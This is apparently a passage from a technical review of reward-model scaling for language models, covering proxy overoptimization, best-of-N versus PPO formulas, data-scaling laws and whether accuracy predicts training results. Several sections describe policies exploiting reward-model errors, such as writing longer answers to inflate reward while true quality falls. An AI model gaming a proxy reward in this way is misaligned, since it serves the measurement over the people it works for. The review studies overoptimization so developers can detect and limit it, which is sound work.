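The larger models didn't pass the threshold much earlier than the small ones. Gao and colleagues say this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artefact of their setup, so 2,000 comparisons is not a safe minimum for other projects.

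One possible explanation for the threshold was that small datasets gave the model too few optimizer steps. To test this, the team trained for four epochs on 2,000 comparisons and for one epoch on 8,000, so both runs took the same number of steps.

| Training run | Validation loss | Improvement over guessing (0.693) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, 1 epoch | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, 4 epochs | 0.684 | 0.009 |
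| 8,000 comparisons, 1 epoch | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The extra epochs reduced the loss only about 7% as much as the extra comparisons did. They left the gold score unchanged, while four times as much data raised it substantially, so too few training steps can't explain the smaller dataset's lower score. But the team chose dataset sizes on either side of the sharp improvement, where new comparisons help most, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a second epoch on 90,000 comparisons.

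The effect of data was also harder to summarise than that of model size. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but α and β didn't follow clean trends, and Gao and colleagues proposed no law for α and β. Aouad and colleagues have since fitted a law for the highest gold score that best-of-N reaches.

### Models left out of the fit

The smooth trends with model size exclude two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which were barely more accurate than guessing and didn't fit the pattern of the others. Gao and colleagues disclose the exclusion and report the two models' validation losses. It is reasonable to leave out models that have learned almost nothing, but it means the trends hold only above a minimum model size. A team that studied only models of that size to save money would have found no useful trend to extrapolate.

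### Does equal loss mean equal robustness?

Gao and colleagues suggested that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of the combination of model size and data that produced it. If so, a developer could measure the loss on held-out comparisons and skip the best-of-N experiment. The team plotted validation loss against the gold score at n = 1,000 and described the result as weak evidence for the idea. Most of the points were averages over several random seeds.

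Individual reward models can depart from this pattern. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies of 44 million parameters on the same data with different seeds. The one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. The differences in loss were small, so the pattern could still hold on average or for larger differences. But a developer who trains a single reward model can't treat a slightly lower loss as a sign of robustness.

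### Reinforcement learning against the same proxies

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiments with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and needed a different formula:

R = d(α − β log d).

Here α was nearly the same for all reward model sizes, and only β changed. The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training, but the alternatives the team tried either extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient.

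Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach either a given improvement or overoptimization. Changes to a policy that are unrelated to the reward still count towards the KL divergence, so a result such as "the gold score peaks at 10 nats" applies only to the method it was measured on. When the team plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores but reached a higher maximum gold score.

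Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence during training to keep the policy close to the original. In this experiment, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score. It had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

The experiments also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. With only two policy sizes, the comparison could easily have missed a gradual trend.

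The reinforcement learning formula also leads to a prediction about collecting fresh comparisons during training. Suppose that a team splits a total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one stage to two adds 0.69βd, and going from two to four adds another 0.69βd. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and the formula must fail when the stages become very short.

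### When the gold score doesn't fall

Coste and colleagues reproduced the main trends with openly available models, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. With n limited to 12,500, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, they found overoptimization hard to see when the labels were clean. To make it visible, they flipped 25% of the training labels, a rate chosen to resemble disagreement among human annotators. The amount of overoptimization in such experiments therefore depends on label noise as well as on model size and data.

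They also tried to prevent the decline by combining five reward models. One method uses the lowest of the five scores, and another subtracts a penalty when the models disagree. With either method, best-of-N showed no overoptimization, even with noisy labels. Averaging the five scores wasn't enough when the labels were noisy. A response that exploits an error in one model can still get a high average if that model overrates it by enough, but its lowest score will be high only if all five models rate it highly.

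Some imperfect proxies cause no decline at all. Adding the same amount to every gold score, for instance, leaves the ranking and therefore best-of-N unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives this example and lists four possible patterns from earlier theoretical work. The formula of Gao and colleagues can produce all four, depending on the signs of its coefficients:

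| α | β | Gold score as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Zero or negative | Rises throughout |
| Positive | Positive | Rises, then falls |
| Negative | Zero or positive | Falls from the start |
| Negative | Negative | Falls, then rises |

A negative α means that the proxy's preferences are worse than random even for small n. Gao's proxies learned from accurate labels, so it isn't surprising that gold reward initially rose for all of them.

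### Average score or win rate

The position of the peak also depends on the scale of the gold scores. If the best gold score in the example with four responses is 10 instead of 3, the gold ranking stays the same, but the averages for best-of-1 to best-of-4 become 3.25, 4.5, 4.0 and 2.0, so the peak moves from n = 3 to n = 2. This is a problem because reward models learn from comparisons, which give only indirect information about how much better one response is than another.

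Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue for measuring the win rate instead, which is how often the chosen response beats one from a comparison policy, with ties counting as half. The win rate depends only on the order of the gold scores, so changing a score from 3 to 10 has no effect if the order stays the same. They prove that if the proxy usually agrees with the gold model on pairs from the original policy, best-of-N with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate under their assumptions. The win rate can still fall if n is too large.

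The win rate is less useful at large n because it has little room to rise. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-N can beat a single response from the original policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 80% for n = 4, 98.5% for n = 64 and 99.9% for n = 1,000. With a nearly perfect reward model, going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples could add at most 0.1 percentage points to the win rate, even if the average gold score were still rising steadily.

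## How the amount of preference data limits best-of-N gains

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons on best-of-N gains, but Aouad and colleagues propose one. For a reward model trained on M comparisons and a policy that may move at most K nats of KL divergence from the original, they argue that the largest attainable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

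Stronger selection raises the gain only while K is smaller than log M. Once K is larger, only more labels raise it. Returns to data diminish quickly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 1 million raises √log M by only 22%, and doubling its value at 10,000 would take 10¹⁶ comparisons.

### A model with unrelated responses

The formula comes from a simplified model with a fixed list of possible responses. Each response's gold score is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A learner sees M comparisons between pairs of responses chosen without knowledge of their scores. Each response is then admissible with probability p, and the policy must choose an admissible one.

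One can think of the admissible set as a new prompt for which only some responses are suitable. Since the learner doesn't know the set in advance, it needs to know the ranks of many responses on the list, not just which one is best. The original policy doesn't depend on the scores or labels, so its average gold score is μ, and the gain is the new policy's average gold score minus μ.

### Two limits on the gain

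The limit from K starts with a general inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the original policy. Aouad and colleagues set f = t × (gold score − μ), where t is any positive number:

1. Under the original policy, the gold score is normal around μ, so the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2).
2. The inequality then gives t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.
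3. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

This is the limit that Mroueh proved more generally.

The limit from M comes from counting responses:

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
2. The learner knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
3. The gain therefore can't exceed that of someone who knows the exact scores of all the compared responses and picks the best admissible one. On average, at most 2pM of them are admissible.
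4. The best of k normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log k) above the mean. A similar calculation, allowing for the random number of admissible responses, gives gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Both limits hold at once, so

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The third step of the data limit optimistically assumes that the learner has access to every exact score, whereas a label only records which of two responses is better.

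### A gain that is achievable

To show that a policy can achieve this kind of growth, Aouad and colleagues construct one. They spend all M comparisons on about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which gives a complete ranking if the labels are exact. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 responses. Once the admissible set is known, the policy takes a random subset of up to e^K admissible responses from the ranking and returns the best one. Choosing the best of s responses uses at most log s nats, so the policy stays within its budget. For large K and M, its gain is close to

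σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

When K is the limit, the guaranteed gain matches the upper bound. When data is the limit, the guaranteed gain is smaller than the upper bound by a factor that approaches √2, because the logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M.

Because the gain grows so slowly, a factor of √2 in the gain corresponds to a large uncertainty in the amount of data. If every response is admissible (p = 1), the upper bound on the gain from 1,000 comparisons equals the gain guaranteed by 2 million. The theorem fixes the shape of the curve, but if a given gain requires at least n comparisons, it could require as many as roughly n².

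Comparing every pair is also wasteful. If the learner could choose each pair after seeing the earlier labels, an ordinary sorting algorithm could rank about 20,000 responses with 300,000 exact comparisons, which would raise the guaranteed gain by about 22%. The theorem covers only pairs chosen in advance, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

They prove the same order of growth for noisy Bradley-Terry labels, but the guarantee is very weak at realistic dataset sizes. The proof subtracts an allowance for ranking errors from the gain. With enough noise to flip about a third of the labels, the allowance at 300,000 comparisons is about 1,500σ, while the gain is only a few σ. The allowance falls below 1σ only beyond roughly 10³⁹ comparisons. For smaller datasets, the proof relies instead on the gain from choosing between two responses, which doesn't grow with M. Actual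 ranking errors surely reduce the gain far less than this worst case, but the evidence for √log M growth with noisy labels at practical sizes has to come from experiments.

### How many samples a dataset justifies

In this model, selection beyond the data limit brings no further gain, so K should grow like log M. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, which means that N should grow as a power of M. The table shows where data becomes the limit, with p = 1:

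| Comparisons | K, from the guaranteed gain | N | K, from the upper bound | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 380 | 9.9 | 54,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.3 | 3,800 | 14.5 | 5.4 million |

A hundred times as much data therefore justifies 10 to 100 times as many samples. The range for any one dataset is too wide to choose N from, so a developer would still need to measure where the gold score peaks.

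Drawing too many samples is also more harmful in practice than in the theorem. The theorem's reward model scores each response at its expected gold score given the comparisons, so a higher proxy score always means a higher gold score on average. The gain from more samples can therefore level off but not fall. With a trained network it can fall, because selecting the highest-scoring response favours those the network overrates. In a related model, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that a highly capable agent maximising an imperfect objective can do worse than a policy chosen with no information, while an agent with suitably limited capabilities does well.

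A different argument leads to a similar rule for reward models that make errors. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the error in a policy's average score by the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, multiplied by a factor that measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. For best-of-N, this factor is N/√(2N − 1), or about 22 for N = 1,000. If the mean squared error falls as M^(−b), N can grow as M^b without loosening the bound, and K again grows in proportion to log M. But with b = 0.3, a hundred times as much data allows only about four times as many samples.

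Sriraman and Block's win-rate analysis is even stricter. Their bound on the loss from overoptimization grows as N · ε · log(1/ε), where ε is the share of ordinary pairs that the proxy and gold models order differently. If each doubling of the data adds 1.1 points of accuracy, a hundred times as much data would lower ε from 30% to about 23%, and the bound would allow almost no increase in N. This is a worst-case bound, and best-of-N usually does much better. Sriraman and Block also propose drawing many samples and returning a random one from a fixed top fraction, such as the top 1%. Extra samples then do no harm, although someone still has to choose the fraction.

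### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on prompts from Chatbot Arena, about a third of them about coding. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 training prompts, which they split into 300 separate pairs per prompt. Their 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for one pass on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs.

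For testing, the policy generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts. The team found the N at which each proxy's average gold score peaked, then fitted a + b·f(M) to the peaks at ten dataset sizes, using four choices of f.

They repeated the analysis for the two smaller proxies with noisy labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They also replaced best-of-N with *exponential tilting*, which gives every response in the pool a weight proportional to e^(β × proxy score), so a larger β favours high-scoring responses more. Tilting is the optimal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They approximated it by reweighting existing responses instead of training a policy.

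The table gives R² for four of the ten settings:

| Proxy and labels | Selection | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, clean | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

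With clean labels and best-of-N, √log M reached 0.989 for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 0.972 for the 4-billion-parameter one. Tilting came within about 0.01 of best-of-N in every setting. The results rule out gains that grow in proportion to M or √M.

### Weaknesses of the fit

The experiment can barely distinguish √log M from log M, because √log M is almost linear in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Even if the gains followed √log M exactly, log M would fit them with an R² of about 0.998. The observed R² difference of 0.002 for the smallest proxy is therefore about as large as this range of data allows, and with noisy labels log M fits better. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, tests across the evaluation prompts favoured √log M, with adjusted p-values below 0.05, but these tests account only for variation between prompts, not between training runs. The two forms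 give similar predictions within the measured range but diverge when extrapolated to tens of millions of comparisons.

The fitted constant a makes the test easier to pass. Without it, √log M predicts that 500 times as much data raises the gain by 40%, but including it lets the formula fit a much larger or smaller rise. A high R² therefore supports the shape of the curve but not the predicted size of the gain.

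As the proxies get larger, √log M fits slightly worse and √M much worse. The gains of larger proxies could therefore be flattening even faster than √log M. None of the four formulas has a finite limit, so a formula that levels off completely might fit better.

It's also unclear whether the number of comparisons is the right variable, because the numbers of prompts and updates grew with it. The team increased M by adding prompts with 300 pairs each, and each weight update used 600 comparisons. The smallest dataset therefore has two prompts and one update, while the largest has 1,000 prompts and 500 updates. Hou and colleagues found that new questions help more than extra solutions to old ones, so spreading the same 300,000 comparisons over more prompts might give a different curve. Gao and colleagues used extra epochs to check whether too few updates explained poor results on small datasets.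 A similar check here could keep all 1,000 prompts, vary the pairs per prompt from 1 to 300, and hold the number of updates constant.

The ten points probably come from a single training run, since the appendix refers to the 0.6-billion-parameter models as checkpoints. The learning rate and order of prompts were fixed, so stopping a long run early gives essentially the same model as a short run on the same first comparisons, and using checkpoints doesn't bias the individual points. But all ten share one initialisation and one order of prompts, and a lucky early batch affects every later point. They would therefore lie close to a smooth curve even if another seed gave a noticeably different curve.

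The team chose the best N on the same 128 prompts it used to report the gain, whereas a developer would have to choose N before seeing the test results. The team's method tends to overstate the gain, because the highest of several noisy averages is usually too high. The bias is probably small, because neighbouring values of N use nearly the same responses. But the large pools of responses don't make up for having few prompts. In Tang and colleagues' bound for a policy's average score, the error from sampling 128 prompts is about 90 times the error from sampling 8,192 responses to each.

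These fits test only how the peak gain depends on M, not the switch between the two limits. At N = 8,192, the KL divergence is about 8.0 nats. If √min(log M, K) held exactly, K would become the limit above roughly 3,000 comparisons, and more data would stop helping. In the experiment, the gains kept growing up to 300,000 comparisons. The theorem allows for this because its constants and the value of p shift the switching point, so the short formula can't predict where the switch happens.

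The agreement between best-of-N and tilting is limited evidence that the law applies to reinforcement learning, because both methods select from the same pool using the same scores, while reinforcement learning has to change the policy's weights. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compared each method's reward with the highest possible at the same KL divergence, on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-N came close to the limit, but PPO and two other common training methods, GRPO and DPO, fell well short.

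Finally, all the labels came from a language model. Gao and colleagues warn that results from such experiments may not carry over to human labels, for instance because reward models are substantially correlated. A proxy might then learn a gold model's preferences more easily than a person's. Aouad and colleagues propose testing human preferences and policy training next.

### Weaknesses of the theorem's assumptions

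These problems with the experiment don't affect the proof. A more serious question is whether the theorem's assumptions describe reward models. The least realistic assumption is that the scores of different responses are independent, which means that a comparison provides no information about responses outside it. Real reward models are useful because they generalise. All 128 test prompts were new, so if each written answer counted as a separate response in the theorem, the proxies should have gained almost nothing on them.

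A reward model that generalises can also exceed the data limit. Suppose that people preferred longer answers. A few comparisons would be enough to learn this, and the reward model could then rank every response to every prompt. Only K would limit the gain, even if M were small. The upper bound on the gain from M comparisons therefore holds for the theorem's list of unrelated responses, but it doesn't limit what a neural network can learn from them. Aouad and colleagues describe the connection as an analogy with a simple selection task. The experiment shows that a curve of the predicted shape fits, but not that it fits for the reason given in the proof.

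The assumption that scores are normally distributed matters more for the growth rate than for the upper bound, which holds for any independent scores with tails no heavier than normal. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tails by a number θ, which is smaller for heavier tails. The average of the best of n draws can grow as fast as (log n)^(1/θ). Normal tails have θ = 2, which gives √log n, and exponential tails have θ = 1, which gives log n. Whether √log M or log M is the better formula could therefore depend on how common exceptionally good responses are.

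Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores for four test prompts and found that they weren't normally distributed. All four distributions had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness from −0.75 to −0.22. If the high tail, which best-of-N depends on, is shorter than a normal distribution's, gains should eventually grow more slowly than √log M, although four prompts are too few to be sure.

A developer can avoid the assumption for the K half of the law. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain grows exactly as √KL when rewards are normally distributed, and they derive a formula for the best possible gain under any distribution. A developer can estimate this gain from the original policy's responses and their reward scores, before any further training. The M half has no equivalent estimate, because that would require predicting what a reward model will learn from comparisons nobody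 has collected yet.

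## Whether accuracy predicts best-of-N and reinforcement learning results

Most scaling experiments on reward models measure only accuracy, because testing a policy costs far more. Running RewardBench 2 on an 8-billion-parameter reward model took Malik and colleagues about eight minutes, while each of their reinforcement learning runs took two days on 16 GPUs. Researchers who stop at accuracy rely on three premises:

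1. More comparisons raise accuracy.
2. A more accurate reward model selects better responses in best-of-N.
3. A reward model that selects better responses also trains a better policy.

The learning curves in earlier sections support predicting a reward model's accuracy from the amount of training data, at least when the test comparisons resemble the training ones. Accuracy predicts best-of-N results fairly well when N is small, but best-of-N results often fail to predict the results of reinforcement learning with the same reward model.

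### Equal accuracy, unequal selection

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-N. If a reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, the response it scores highest among any N also has the highest gold score, so no other reward model can pick a better one.

Real reward models make mistakes, and accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Take ten responses with gold scores from 1 to 10. Reward model A ranks the worst response first and orders the other nine correctly. Reward model B ranks the best response last and orders the other nine correctly. Each gets 9 of the 45 pairs wrong, so both have an accuracy of 80%. The table gives the average gold score of the pick when best-of-n draws n different responses from the ten:

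| n | Perfect reward model | A (overrates the worst) | B (underrates the best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| 8 | 9.8 | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |

A and B do equally well at n = 2, where accuracy is how often best-of-2 picks the better response. As n grows, A's overrated response appears in more of the draws and is picked every time. B stays exactly 1 point below the perfect reward model, because the second-best response is nearly as good as the best one, which B misses.

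Two reward models with the same accuracy can swap rank as N grows. Suppose each answer from a policy has a 10% chance of being correct, and a verifier (a reward model that only accepts or rejects) checks the answers. A lenient verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. A strict verifier accepts 70% of correct answers and no wrong ones. Both have a pairwise accuracy of 85% if ties count as half, which is how *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines AUROC. If the system submits a random accepted answer, then with one sample it has a 9% chance of submitting a correct answer using the lenient verifier and 7% using the strict one. With 20 samples, the chances are 33% and 77%. More samples can't raise the lenient verifier's result above 33%, because two thirds of the answers it accepts are wrong.

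*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that, for such verifiers in general, false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N times the false acceptance rate, compared with a verifier that accepts the same share of correct answers and no wrong ones. If the false acceptance rate is 1%, the loss is at most 5 percentage points with five samples, but with 100 samples the bound reaches 100 points and rules nothing out. Results at small N, where false acceptances have less effect, are therefore weak evidence about results at large N.

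### How well accuracy predicts best-of-16

Malik's team tested the link between accuracy and best-of-N results on 113 reward models and seven sets of tasks covering mathematics, coding, instruction following, factual questions, general reasoning and chat. For each prompt, Tulu 3 SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model, generated 16 responses, and each reward model picked one. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. Scores on one part of the benchmark often correlated with results on related tasks. For example, scores on the mathematics questions were especially good predictors of results on mathematics and coding tasks.

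This strongly supports using accuracy at N = 16, but the conditions were favourable. The reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The team also deliberately chose a fairly weak policy. When stronger models wrote the responses, more of the 16 were correct, so the choice of reward model mattered less, and results on the different tasks stopped correlating even with each other. Accuracy will probably predict results less well for a developer who has a strong policy and a shortlist of good reward models.

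### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues had earlier found that reward models with similar accuracy can choose different responses. For each task and model size, they fine-tuned the models from five pretraining runs five times each, producing 25 reward models of nearly equal accuracy. When choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue and at every size.

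When reward models pick different responses from the same 16, the picks may be equally good. But reward models from other pretraining runs gave the picks significantly lower scores than the reward model that had chosen them. The gap was smaller for reward models from the same pretraining run, presumably because they shared some of the choosing model's errors. The gap persisted in the larger models. Reinforcement learning also made the reward models disagree more about how to rank the policy's responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

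These results make it harder to rely on Gao and colleagues' suggestion that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust. With one seed per dataset size, a learning curve could be smooth for accuracy but erratic for best-of-N.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Best-of-N uses only the order of the reward model's scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. In its basic form, reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it, weighting each response by its distance from the average.

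Take three equally likely responses with gold scores of −1, 0 and 1. A reward model that scores them −0.01, 0 and 0.01 has perfect accuracy, and best-of-N would make the same choices with it as with the gold scores. In reinforcement learning, however, each push is 100 times weaker. Razin's team measures this with *reward variance*, the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

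V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to the gold score as well as the proxy score.

Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix the example, so the researchers put their reward models on a common scale before comparing variances. The problem is harder to fix when a reward model gives widely different scores to some responses but nearly the same score to those the policy is likely to write. Which responses are likely depends on the policy, so the same reward model can train one policy quickly and another slowly.

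A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve it and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The inaccurate model scores one excellent response much higher than the rest, which it ranks in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2%. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate adjustable weight for every response, which no language model has. It shows that accuracy is insufficient in principle to ensure fast improvement, but not how often this matters.

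Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of six reward models. Five were trained in the usual way on mixtures of response pairs written by the policy and pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. The sixth was the gold reward model with its scores moved closer together but kept in the same order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
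|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the rise in the policy's gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The gold score rose much more slowly with the squeezed model than with less accurate ones. Early in training, it rose faster with some ordinary reward models than with the gold reward model itself.

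The negative correlation for accuracy on the policy's own responses depends heavily on the squeezed model, which the researchers built to make their point. This accuracy and reward variance rank the five ordinary reward models in the same order, so we can't tell from them which one matters. The contrast between the two accuracy columns is of more practical use, because it shows that testing on another model's responses would favour the reward model trained without any policy pairs, which was a poor teacher.

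Accuracy also matters more as training continues. With an inaccurate reward model, the gold score levelled off sooner and could then fall. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy, but it was too inaccurate for the gold score to rise correspondingly.

### Policies trained with seventeen reward models

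Malik's team used 17 of their reward models to train Tulu 3 SFT with PPO. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. The table groups the results by how well each reward model matched the policy and its training prompts:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine matched to the policy and prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
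| Three trained on reversed labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three built from a different model | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The nine matched reward models differed by up to 19 points in accuracy, but the policies trained with them differed by at most 1.2 points in score. The three most accurate models also did best at best-of-16, yet one of them improved the policy by just 0.4 points. All three started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but had different later training.

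Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO result is about 0.72. Without the three trained on reversed labels, it is about −0.72. Excluding the same three lowers the best-of-16 correlation from 0.92 to 0.66. Accuracy can therefore identify a broken reward model for either use, but among working ones it helps choose between them only for best-of-N. The PPO correlation turns negative partly because the set was chosen to include several mismatched reward models, so −0.72 isn't an estimate for reward models in general.

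It's unclear why the mismatched reward models failed. They could score the original policy's responses well enough to lead at best-of-16, so the failure may begin when training changes those responses. The prompts also differed between the two tests. The reported PPO results come from the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any later decline and may make the nine matched reward models look more alike than they would after longer training.

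### Reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) report compares model sizes in a more controlled way. The team trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 Instruct family on 82,000 comparisons, then used each one to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose with size, from 92.0% to 93.2%, 93.6% and 95.2%. This is a gain of slightly less than 1 point per doubling of model size, and the error rate fell by 40% overall.

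The largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, gave the best policy on Arena Hard after a correction for style. The policy trained with the smallest reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers, and its Arena Hard result depended heavily on whether the team applied this correction. The largest model kept response lengths much more stable. It also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition than the smallest, while coding results differed by less than 1%.

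Here accuracy and policy quality both improved with reward model size, but a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better Arena Hard result. The team suspects that small differences above 90% no longer matter much, and that a reward model's particular weaknesses, such as a bias towards length, matter more. Smaller reward models also gave noisier scores, and keeping training stable with them took extra measures, including a KL penalty and rescaling the scores within each group of responses. A larger reward model may be worth the extra compute even when it is barely more accurate.

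The comparison covers only scalar reward models. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA switched to a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters. Benchmark scores can also fail to predict training results for generative models. *R-Align* (2026) compares two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, with similar accuracy on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. One pair can't show how common this is, but *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites earlier experiments by Wen and colleagues in which reward models of similar accuracy also produced very different policies.

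### Attempts at a better predictor

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, try to improve accuracy as a metric by ignoring mistakes that are unlikely to harm reinforcement learning. If a response scores below the policy's average, training generally makes it less likely, so it usually doesn't matter exactly how low the score is.

Some reward model mistakes even help training. Suppose that the best response has a gold score of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the others have −1. If the policy writes the mediocre response far more often than the best one, training on the gold scores first makes it concentrate on the mediocre response, and progress then stalls. With a reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly towards the best response.

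Their *harm-aware accuracy* counts a comparison as correct if

score of the rejected response < max(score of the preferred response, policy's average score).

For instance, suppose the preferred response scores 0.1, the rejected one scores 0.3, and the policy's responses average 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training would make both responses less likely. Computing the average requires sampling from the policy, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

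The team trained each of four policies, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, three times with each of 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, and using it to choose the reward model usually lost less of the possible gain. But the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to comparisons whose responses the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help. Shang and colleagues conclude that reliable evaluation remains an open problem.

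Another approach is to make the test more like the intended use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly better with best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. This is encouraging for personalised assistants, but a benchmark built for one use may not predict results for another.

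### Which curve to measure

For best-of-N with up to about 16 samples, it is reasonable to plot accuracy against the number of comparisons, provided that the test pairs come from the policy the developer will use. For hundreds or thousands of samples, it is better to replace accuracy with the gold score of the selected response at the planned N. The best amount of data can differ between the two curves. In *WorldPM*, for example, the best picks on one benchmark came from a checkpoint trained on only 4% of the comparisons.

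For reinforcement learning, the scaling curve should track the quality of the trained policy. Training a policy for every cell of a grid usually takes too much compute, but repeated runs at a few dataset sizes can show whether more comparisons still help. Accuracy can first rule out bad reward models, and then accuracy and reward variance on the policy's own responses can help to choose among the rest. Malik and colleagues recommend adopting the training recipe of a high-scoring public reward model instead of the model itself, so that the developer can start from the same model family as the policy and use matching prompts.

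## What a scaling study costs and where the cost can be cut

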